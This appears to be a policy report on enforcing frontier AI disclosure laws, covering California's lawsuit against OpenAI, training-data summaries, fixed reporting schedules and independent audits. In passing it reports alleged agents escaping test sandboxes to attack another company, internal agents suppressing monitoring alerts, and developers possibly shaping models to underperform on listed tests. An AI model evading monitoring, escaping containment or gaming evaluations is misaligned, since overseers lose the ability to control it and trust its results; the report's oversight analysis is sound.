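Alabama also demanded drafts and earlier versions of each document, an explanation for anything withheld as legally privileged, and a sworn statement from whoever compiled the answers. An enforcer would need these records to establish when OpenAI discovered the attack or to compare its public statements with what its staff knew. SB 53 has no comparable list of internal records that California's Attorney General can demand.

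California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he also said that month that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. Around October 1, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models.

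### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint also covers up to 100 parties that the state may name later. The state claims that OpenAI kept developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, although the company had assured the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight.

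The complaint has two legal bases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers harm or danger to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

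The California Attorney General's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53, and the state does not seek SB 53's penalties in either of its two claims. The state could still use SB 53 to support its case, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law allows it to rely on breaches of other statutes. But a victory for California would not by itself show that SB 53's disclosure duties can be enforced, because this is a consumer-protection and nuisance case.

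The state's evidence comes partly from OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

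Other developers may conclude from this that candor is dangerous, because a company that publishes nothing about its failures gives a prosecutor less to quote. Mandatory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, since every developer would have to disclose the same kind of event. What OpenAI announced in October is a better candidate for an SB 53 incident report than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were in internal use rather than in a test of hacking ability. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public can't see it.

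### Why not SB 53?

The Attorney General probably relied on older laws in large part because of their remedies, though this is an inference. Under SB 53, he can seek only a civil penalty. In this case, he wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A prosecutor who considers the testing itself dangerous would have more use for an order to test differently than for a fine for describing the tests badly.

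The fines are also calculated differently. California requests $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or $5,000 for a violation by both named companies. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted consumer violations by the number of people a company misled. Under that method, the maximum would be $1 million for 200 people and $500 million for 100,000. Judges can set much lower amounts, and the state would have to prove each violation.

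An SB 53 claim would also have been harder to win. A late-reporting claim would have contradicted the Office of Emergency Services, and a false-statement claim would have had to concern catastrophic risk and overcome the good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't have these obstacles, so the state can argue that OpenAI misled customers about ordinary matters such as monitoring and network security.

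A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework looks more promising at first, because the July attack gives obvious reason to question two statements in the framework. OpenAI wrote that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections) and that it continuously monitors the environments of its frontier models. OpenAI could reply that it did have a sandbox, which failed, and that it had promised safeguards, not that they would always work.

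OpenAI also limited the framework's risk-assessment process to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. One of the models in the July attack had not been released, and the agents were taking part in a test. The state might have spent months arguing over whether the framework covered them, a question it does not face under nuisance law.

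The choice may also protect SB 53 for now. If Bonta had relied on the act, OpenAI could have used the case to challenge its validity, as xAI had already challenged another California disclosure law, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Unfair Competition Law is much better established. Prosecutors could still ask to amend the complaint to add an SB 53 claim if documents from this case support one.

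### The dispute over the subpoenas

California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas is the best evidence so far of how hard it can be to prove a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI gave it mostly public material and some redacted external messages. Bonta's office also says the scope of the problem isn't fully known because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In the complaint, Bonta blames this gap on the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

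When OpenAI received the subpoena, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident and the company's response. After the lawsuit, he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and notified affected organizations.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI gave the state a count of its incidents, which few companies would do willingly. But the published reports don't replace the internal records the state wants, and the review by METR and Redwood Research left out how well OpenAI had responded. Until a judge reviews the requests and the answers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld too much or California asked for more than it was entitled to.

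The lawsuit should help the state, because a party to a civil case can ask the court to order the other side to produce documents and answer questions under oath. But if California finally gets the records this way, it will have had to sue before seeing much of its evidence. That would be risky in an SB 53 case, where the state may need such records to know whether a statement was false.

### Requests for information in Europe

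The European Commission can request information from providers without going to court. Its requests under the AI Act date from August 2026, and no fine or formal finding of breach is publicly known to have followed. A request does not allege a violation, and both the request and the provider's answer can remain unpublished.

Such a request could settle much of the argument about OpenAI's missing tiers. OpenAI's framework is also its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, and signatories to the Code send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could look for the tiers in Astra's report and ask OpenAI for any that were missing, though Californians might learn nothing from the exchange.

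The closest European example of a completed transparency case comes from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under that act, fining X €120 million for three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity without meaningfully verifying who was behind the accounts. Its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, such as the content of an advertisement and who had paid for it. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data.

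The act lists what an advertising archive must contain, so officials could compare X's archive with the list. The ban on deceptive design is much vaguer, but the Commission enforced it too. It could see what the checkmark looked like and how users obtained one, and it knew what the symbol had meant before X began selling it. Much of the evidence for both breaches was on X's website.

The complaint about OpenAI's missing tiers similarly relies on public evidence, which would not exist for a hidden result like that of Northfield's fifth test.

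The X case also took a long time. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed the fine almost two years after the proceedings began. An AI Act case that started in August 2026 and moved at the same speed would end in the summer of 2028. By comparison, OpenAI made the three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint within about three months.

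## Would a fixed list of required data make the duties enforceable?

Officials could check X's advertising archive because they had a list of what it must contain. SB 53 has no such list for safety tests. A data schedule, which is a fixed list of the items, formats and dates required in a disclosure, would give enforcers one.

In Kaplow's terms, a fixed list of required data turns part of a standard into a rule. Its main advantage is that anyone can see when a field is empty. If California had a form with a box for each risk tier, OpenAI would have had to fill in the boxes for GPT-6 Astra or leave an obvious gap, and nobody would have needed to argue about whether it had promised to publish the tiers. Readers could also compare two developers line by line, which is hard when each company designs its own summary, and an auditor would know which figures to look for in a company's files.

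California and the EU already have such lists, mostly for training data. Companies' answers show that the wording of each item matters a lot.

### California's 12 items

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to document their training data on their websites. It covers far more companies than SB 53, although AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defense. The first documentation was due by January 1, 2026, and developers must post documentation before each new release or substantial modification, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services".

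OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all of the company's generative AI systems at once. The table sets its answers beside the 12 items. (Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model processes.)

| Item in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers; no owner named |
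| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, image, audio and audiovisual |
| Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It partners with third parties for access; no mention of a purchase or license |
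| Whether the data include personal information | Some "may include" it |
| Whether the data include aggregate consumer information | Some "may include" it |
| Cleaning and processing | "a variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Whether it uses synthetic data | Yes |

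OpenAI's summary responds to nearly every item, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) also found that it touches on each of the 12 categories. But several items require a developer to disclose *whether* something is true, and answering "may" doesn't do that.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's disclosure as a similarly brief statement that covers everything from its advertising services to YouTube and the Gemini models. Google did state that some of its datasets include aggregate consumer information, personal information or both. Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three and described some of its methods for acquiring and processing data, but according to Goodwin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named specific datasets. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, published a *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) with numbered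 items under headings such as "Sources and Owners of Datasets".

A customer who wants to avoid systems trained on personal data can learn little from comparing these pages. Google's and OpenAI's datasets may both contain personal data, but neither company disclosed how much or for which product.

AB 2013's list was originally stricter. Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected that the bill was hard to carry out and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers also let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the act neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. AB 2013 therefore fixes the topics in advance but leaves the content of each answer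 almost as open as SB 53 does. xAI has challenged even this weaker list in court.

### The European forms

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the AI Act's template for training-data summaries as a "common minimal baseline". The template has tick boxes, size ranges and fields for names and dates.

OpenAI has also filled in this form, so its answers show how a stricter format changes what the same company discloses. In its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers only that model, OpenAI gave several details that are not on its California page. It disclosed that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, that some of this came from Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), and that it had collected all the data by August 6, 2026. It also named three of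 its own models that had generated synthetic data.

The form also makes some evasions easier to see. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the field for the "most relevant domain names crawled" requires a provider to list the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of data it scraped, or the top 5 percent if it is a small or medium-sized company. OpenAI entered categories such as "legal and government resources" and named no domains. It also ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No" on a question about commercial licensing agreements with rights holders. An official at the AI Office could see the problem in a few minutes and write to the company about it, though OpenAI could argue that the domain field calls only for a summary.

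Specific dates also let an investigator compare a company's answers. OpenAI wrote on its California page that it started collecting data in about 2018, but it gave the crawling period for Astra as March 2013 to May 2026. This may not be an error. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date probably refers to material that someone else had collected. But an investigator could ask OpenAI to explain the difference, which she couldn't do if it had only written "a variety of data sources".

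Dates also help establish whether a summary was published on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after the duty to publish a summary had begun. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29. Both are labeled "v1". OpenAI may have posted earlier versions under another label, but if these were the first, both were months late and appeared just before the Commission could start imposing fines on August 2. The summary for Astra is dated September 2, one day before the model reached the EU market.

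Providers must also keep the form current. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains a model further should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it significantly. Because all providers use the same form, outsiders can collect the results. For example, one public archive holds the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its Apertus 1.5 model.

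The Code of Practice adds two longer lists of information that companies give to officials and mostly do not publish. The Model Documentation Form covers how a company built its model, including the number of parameters, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. For each item, the form shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. An official would learn a lot from the form about how the model was built but little about its dangers.

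The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with how the provider ran and scored each evaluation and how the results compare across versions of the model. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If Northfield had signed the Code, its fifth biology test would clearly belong in the report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Code only encourages signatories to consider making their technical documentation public.

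The Commission had already learned from regulating online platforms that a list of topics may not be enough. The Digital Services Act specified which figures on content moderation platforms had to publish, such as the number of complaints and of orders from authorities. But platforms used their own categories and formats, so readers could not easily compare the reports. In November 2024 the Commission adopted uniform templates with fixed categories and reporting periods. Platforms had to collect data in this form from July 2025, and the first uniform reports came due in early 2026. AB 2013 still lists only required topics and sets no common form.

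### Evidence from a voluntary list

The Foundation Model Transparency Index resembles a fixed list of required data, except that no law enforces it. Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each requiring a specific disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They discussed the answers they had scored differently, then gave each company a chance to respond.

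The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40.69 out of 100. IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. On risk, companies disclosed general information more often than results:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which risks they considered | 9 |
| Thresholds at which they treat a risk as too high | 7 |
| Outside parties they hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
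| Risk tests run before release and published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well their safeguards work | 3 |
| A risk test that outsiders could repeat | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

These figures come from before SB 53 took effect, so they show roughly what companies disclosed voluntarily. A schedule would probably add most by requiring the information in the other rows, because a general duty to "describe" risks would mostly produce the information in the first row, which most companies already publish.

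Specific questions seem to get companies to disclose more. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index was the first edition to require participating companies to submit reports on each indicator, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, some companies disclosed for the first time how they protect their model weights. However, participation was voluntary, and it fell from 14 companies in 2024 to seven in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

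IBM's score is weaker evidence that frontier developers could fill in such a list. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model, so the company probably has fewer secrets to protect. The drop from the 2024 average of 58 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced or changed most of the indicators and assessed a different group of companies.

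### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that data-transparency laws fail because of three gaps. Two of those colleagues, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Index, so the two works are not fully independent.

The specification gap is the difference between what lawmakers want and what they require companies to disclose. For example, a person may want to know whether a model's training data include her personal information, but AB 2013 entitles her only to learn whether the datasets contain any personal information. To answer her question, she would need a way to search the data herself, which none of the current laws examined provides.

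Even a specific disclosure requirement needs something to make companies meet it. Supporters of AI transparency often cite the nutrition label as a model, but Shen and colleagues consider it a warning. When the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that the labels on 48 percent of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food labels, with their fixed units and layout, are about as close to a fixed list of required data as any law gets, yet the numbers were often wrong because nobody checked most of them. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, so California's Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

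The third gap, the outcome gap, occurs when companies disclose accurately but nobody's behavior improves. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, they listed it as an ingredient more often, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. OpenAI's "may include" wording works in a similar way. A developer that warns of copyrighted and personal data in every product is unlikely to be caught hiding either, but readers can no longer use the warning to tell products apart.

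The argument applies only partly to safety disclosures. The enforcement gap is just as wide, but a fixed list should work better in one respect, because safety disclosures should be easier to check. Outsiders can rarely confirm a model's training data by using the model, since it can memorize a text without ever reproducing it. They can repeat a safety test if they have access to the same model and know how the developer ran the test. The outcome gap may also be narrower, because an official who reads that a model crossed a danger threshold can act on it even if no customer cares.

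### Why the number of attempts matters

One test result shows what a safety schedule would need to contain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a computer network. One checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one finished it in 6 of 10.

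It's tempting to conclude that the model became twice as capable. But ten attempts are few, and luck can move the result a long way. A confidence interval shows which true success rates fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

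[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 of 10, *p* is 0.3 and the formula gives about 0.356 ± 0.248, or 11 to 60 percent. The other rows below use the same formula. The second and third rows are the institute's results, and the rest are invented for comparison.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
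| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–69% |

The two real intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 37 percent chance of a gap at least this large if both checkpoints were equally capable. These 20 attempts can't establish that the later checkpoint is better, though it may well be. With 100 attempts per checkpoint and the same rates, the intervals would no longer overlap. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions.

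Suppose Northfield had these two results and wrote in its transparency report that "the model completed the attack in 30 percent of attempts". The sentence would be true of the earlier checkpoint. If the company released the later one, the figure would be wrong for the model readers can use, and without a version number they could not tell.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model's true success rate is 30 percent, it has a 34 percent chance of failing three times in a row. A developer that stopped after those three failures could truthfully write that its model had never finished the attack, even though the confidence interval for 0 successes in 3 attempts extends to 56 percent.

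A danger threshold makes the problem more serious. If Northfield's framework sets the threshold at a 50 percent success rate, 3 of 10 is below it and 6 of 10 is above it, but a true rate of 50 percent fits both results. Northfield should have to decide before testing whether to compare the threshold with the observed rate or with the top of the interval, because otherwise it could choose whichever clears the model.

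Readers also need to know the test conditions. The number of successes could rise from three to six because the model had more computing time, better hacking tools or hints from a human, because its safeguards were off, or because the simulated network had no defenders.

### A short schedule

These problems suggest a form with six fields, which a developer would complete for each test of a catastrophic risk:

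| Field | Required entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version tested, exact version released, and any training in between |
| Test | Name and version of the test, who ran it, and the dates |
| Attempts | Number planned, started, excluded (with reasons) and successful |
| Conditions | Tools, time and computing limits, human help, and whether safeguards were on |
| Result | Success rate, 95% interval, and the threshold in the developer's framework |
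| Other tests | Every other test of the same risk in the past 12 months on this model or an earlier version of it, including unfinished tests, or "none" |

A developer that needs to withhold an entry would write "withheld" and give the reason, so that readers don't mistake a redaction for an entry left blank. Some test details would help an attacker, so the developer could leave them out of the public version and send a fuller copy to the regulator. An incident report would need its own short list, with separate dates for the event, the first alert, the discovery and the report. The developer probably already has most of this information in its test logs.

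The first field deals with Northfield's claim that outside evaluators tested the released model, when they had tested an earlier version. The company would have to enter either two different version numbers or a false one.

With the last field, Northfield could no longer justify omitting the fifth biology test by arguing that every summary leaves things out, or that the test was exploratory research outside its framework. It would have to list the test or make a false entry. That makes the breach much easier to define and prove, but hardly easier to detect, because a false "none" looks the same as a true one. The regulator could reduce this problem by naming a few tests that every developer must run, since anyone would notice a missing row for one of those. This would not reveal a test that Northfield had designed itself and told nobody about.

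### Objections to fixed lists

Lists go out of date, especially in AI. Once two models both complete a simulated attack in 10 of 10 attempts, the reported result no longer distinguishes them, although one may be far more dangerous against a harder target. The EU template has a similar problem with the size of training data. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, images, audio and video, and a successor trained on ten times as much data would have the same four ticks. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of their 100 indicators unchanged in the 2025 edition and wrote 55 new ones. If a legislature had put the original list into a statute in 2023, it would have had to rewrite most of it within about two years.

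The names of tests and the size ranges in a fixed list will need frequent replacement, but the model version, the number of attempts and the test conditions will still matter for future tests. A sensible statute would specify these lasting fields and leave the names of tests to an annex that an agency can change.

The second objection is that lists invite box-ticking. OpenAI's California page is good evidence for it. Tyler Johnston alleged in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that an AI system had written Anthropic's AB 2013 document. He relied on an AI detector, which can be wrong, and a machine-written disclosure can still be accurate. But if a company can satisfy a legal duty by having a chatbot produce plausible text for 12 headings, the headings are too loose. Requiring numbers and yes-or-no answers leaves less room for evasion but doesn't eliminate it, as the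 "Other" box shows, so somebody has to be able to reject evasive answers.

Companies can also prepare for a named test. A developer might train its model on similar problems, or on the questions themselves, and then report a result that reveals little about the model's behavior elsewhere. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the developer may instead be tempted to produce a model that does badly on it but well on an unlisted test. Such preparation is hard to rule out because none of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

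The most serious objection to a fixed list is that it can miss new risks. A form drafted in 2024 would probably have included biological weapons and hacking, but might have had no field for agents that leave their test environment and attack another company. A developer that had completed every field could then argue in its defense that it had disclosed everything lawmakers considered important. In that case, a list alone could be worse than SB 53's vague ban on misleading statements.

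### A list, a general duty and someone to update it

These objections apply to a list that stands alone. US securities law combines a list with a general duty. Companies must file specific information, and Rule 12b-20 also requires them to add any material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading. A frontier AI law could do the same by keeping SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements, adding a minimum list of required data, and providing that completing the list does not excuse a misleading report. A developer that learned of a new danger would then have to disclose it if leaving it out would make the rest of the report misleading.

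The two parts could carry different penalties. A blank or late field needs little investigation, so it could draw a small daily fine with no materiality test. New York and Illinois already charge large developers $1,000 a day for failing to register. At that rate, leaving a field empty for a year would cost $365,000, which is minor for a company of Northfield's size, but the regulator would need almost no proof to impose it. The larger penalties would remain for false entries and misleading statements.

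A regulator would also have to keep the list current. It could review the named tests every year, drop those that no longer distinguish between models, and quickly add a required data field after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission already has the power to do this, and New York's office arguably does, but in California the Legislature would have to give a regulator that power or write the list itself.

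This arrangement has risks. The companies that weakened AB 2013 in the Legislature could also lobby an agency, with less press attention. A cautious agency might keep adding fields and never remove any, until nobody reads the form. A small office may also struggle to check the submissions, although software could help with the first pass. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies, it found information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, but missed information the team had found on 4 to 16. People still had to decide whether the agent's findings were relevant.

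A hybrid of a fixed list and a general duty looks better than either alone, especially for version numbers, attempts and dates, where a precise requirement adds little work and prevents real disputes. It would do little about a developer willing to enter false answers, unless someone with access to the company's logs compares them with the form.

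## Can independent auditors verify a qualitative disclosure?

An auditor compares what a company claims with what its records show. Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire one each year from 2028. Cooley describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor at Northfield could read the test logs, find the fifth biology test and ask why the transparency report leaves it out. Whether she could call the report misleading depends on the standard she has for judging it.

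### What an audit does

An auditor gathers evidence about someone else's claim, judges the claim against criteria (the benchmarks that define a correct claim), and reports her conclusion with a stated level of assurance. Outside ordinary financial audits, many accountants follow the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000), which has two levels. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to support a positive opinion, for example that a report is accurate in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor concludes only that she found nothing to suggest the report was wrong.

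Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should not accept a job unless the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria must, among other things, be reliable, meaning that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent conclusions.

Suppose two auditors separately check Northfield's sentence "We found no significant risk." Both see all five test results, one of which is above the threshold. One auditor decides that this result is significant. The other accepts the scientists' view that it was a fluke. Neither has made a mistake, because nobody has defined "significant". If Northfield had written "No test result exceeded the thresholds in our framework", both would have quickly found the sentence false.

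An auditor therefore still needs a specific duty to check against. If neither the law nor the company has set a benchmark, the auditor, rather than a court, has to choose one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that specific criteria help auditors agree, since its two scorers agreed closely.

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) gives an older example from the Chicago grain trade. Farmers brought in wagonloads of varying quality, and each buyer had to inspect the load himself. Inspectors became useful once the Chicago Board of Trade defined grades, because they could then assign a grade to each load and a receipt would mean the same thing to everyone.

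Frontier AI has no such grades yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from universities, evaluation groups and policy institutes, found no universally accepted set of audit criteria that is detailed enough. An auditor can use the developer's own framework instead, but then the company has written the criteria for its own audit. If Northfield promises only that it "may" use outside evaluators, the auditor has no breach to report when it skips an outside test.

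### The Illinois audit, step by step

The duty covers only large frontier developers. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. A developer that passes $500 million for the first time during 2028 becomes large on January 1, 2029, so its duty would start on April 1, 2029.

The developer then hires an independent third party to check its compliance with section 10 of the act. DLA Piper (2026) summarizes this as the section on frontier AI frameworks, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly shows that it also contains the duties to publish transparency reports and submit internal-use summaries, the limits on redactions, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. So the auditor has to assess Northfield's sentence about biological risk as well as whether the company followed its procedures. The audit doesn't cover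 section 15, which contains the incident reporting rules. The auditor therefore wouldn't check whether Northfield met the 72-hour deadline, though she would check whether it followed its own process for identifying incidents.

| Step | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether the experience is sufficient |
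| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay does not depend on the result | Consulting work, later jobs with the developer, reliance on one client |
| Method | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards, since none is specific to frontier AI |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether "materials" includes the model itself, and whether staff must answer questions |
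| Conclusion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any "material deviations" | How serious a failure must be to count |
| Timing | An audit every year | The period it covers and when the auditor must finish |

The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. It must explain each material deviation and its rationale, describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information she reviewed, list the people who took part, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

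"Substantially complied" is the least certain of these terms. Northfield may have covered all ten framework topics and published every report on time but left out one test result. An auditor who counts duties would call that substantial compliance, but one who weighs them by importance would not, because the missing result concerned the danger the act exists to address. The separate duty to describe material deviations helps, since the first auditor would still have to report the omission if she thought it material. But "material" is undefined, and a court would struggle with it too.

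The auditor recommends ways for the developer to improve its "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", and does not have to judge whether the framework itself is good. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should therefore get a clean report.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. But the act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so a developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish either document until well into 2029.

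Only the developer has a clear right to the unredacted audit report, which it must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The agency and the Attorney General may ask for access, but only to the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from the state's public records law if officials obtain them. That suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain some of these documents, perhaps through a subpoena, though the audit provisions give officials no right to demand them.

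The arrangement has a clear advantage over the other state laws: an outsider will check, for the first time, whether a developer redacted only what it was allowed to. The auditor can do this because it sees the unredacted documents and section 10 limits redactions to what is necessary. The next year's auditor can apply the same test to the redactions in this year's audit report.

### California's two laws on auditors

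On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If Northfield chose to have an outside auditor check its compliance with SB 53, the auditor would have to register. A laboratory that only tests a model for dangerous abilities probably would not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

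To register, an auditor only has to supply its name, contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and keep the documentation behind their results for at least 10 years. Their reports must identify limits, such as matters within the scope that they did not assess and material gaps in their access. The Illinois act has no equally direct requirement to disclose gaps.

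The report goes to the company that paid for it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. The agency may remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to respond, or refer the case to the Attorney General.

Senate Bill 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The same agency must publish criteria for this designation by January 1, 2028. It must consider each auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also adopt procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a security lapse. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers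 from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards.

The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary. Under the act, no developer needs an audit to build or release a model in California. The act does give companies one reason to get an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met one of the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

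SB 813 could still help Illinois. If California's working groups produce criteria that auditors accept, an Illinois auditor could cite them as the "best practices" that the state's act mentions but doesn't identify. The timing is tight, though, because California's deadline for publishing the criteria for designation falls on the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

### Evaluators from outside

Developers also give outsiders access under arrangements other than compliance audits. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed and for a developer that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators do not certify that the developer's public statements are true, although their test results would expose a statement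 that contradicts them.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see a test while it is running, before anyone decides what to put in a summary. She would have been much more likely to notice Northfield's fifth test than a visitor who arrives a year later. But the company decides what she may see and publish, unless a contract or a law specifies this.

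| Arrangement | Does a law require it? | Official recognition | Access | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Yes, from 2028 | None | Legal right to "reasonably necessary" materials | Developer in full; officials and public with redactions |
| Audit under AB 1405 | No, but the auditor must register from 2029 | Registration | By agreement with the developer | Developer |
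| Verification under SB 813 | No | State designation | By agreement with the developer | Developer; the state gets a yearly report on the verifier's methods |
| External evaluation under the EU Code | Only a commitment by signatories | None | Adequate access, as the Code puts it | Developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office |
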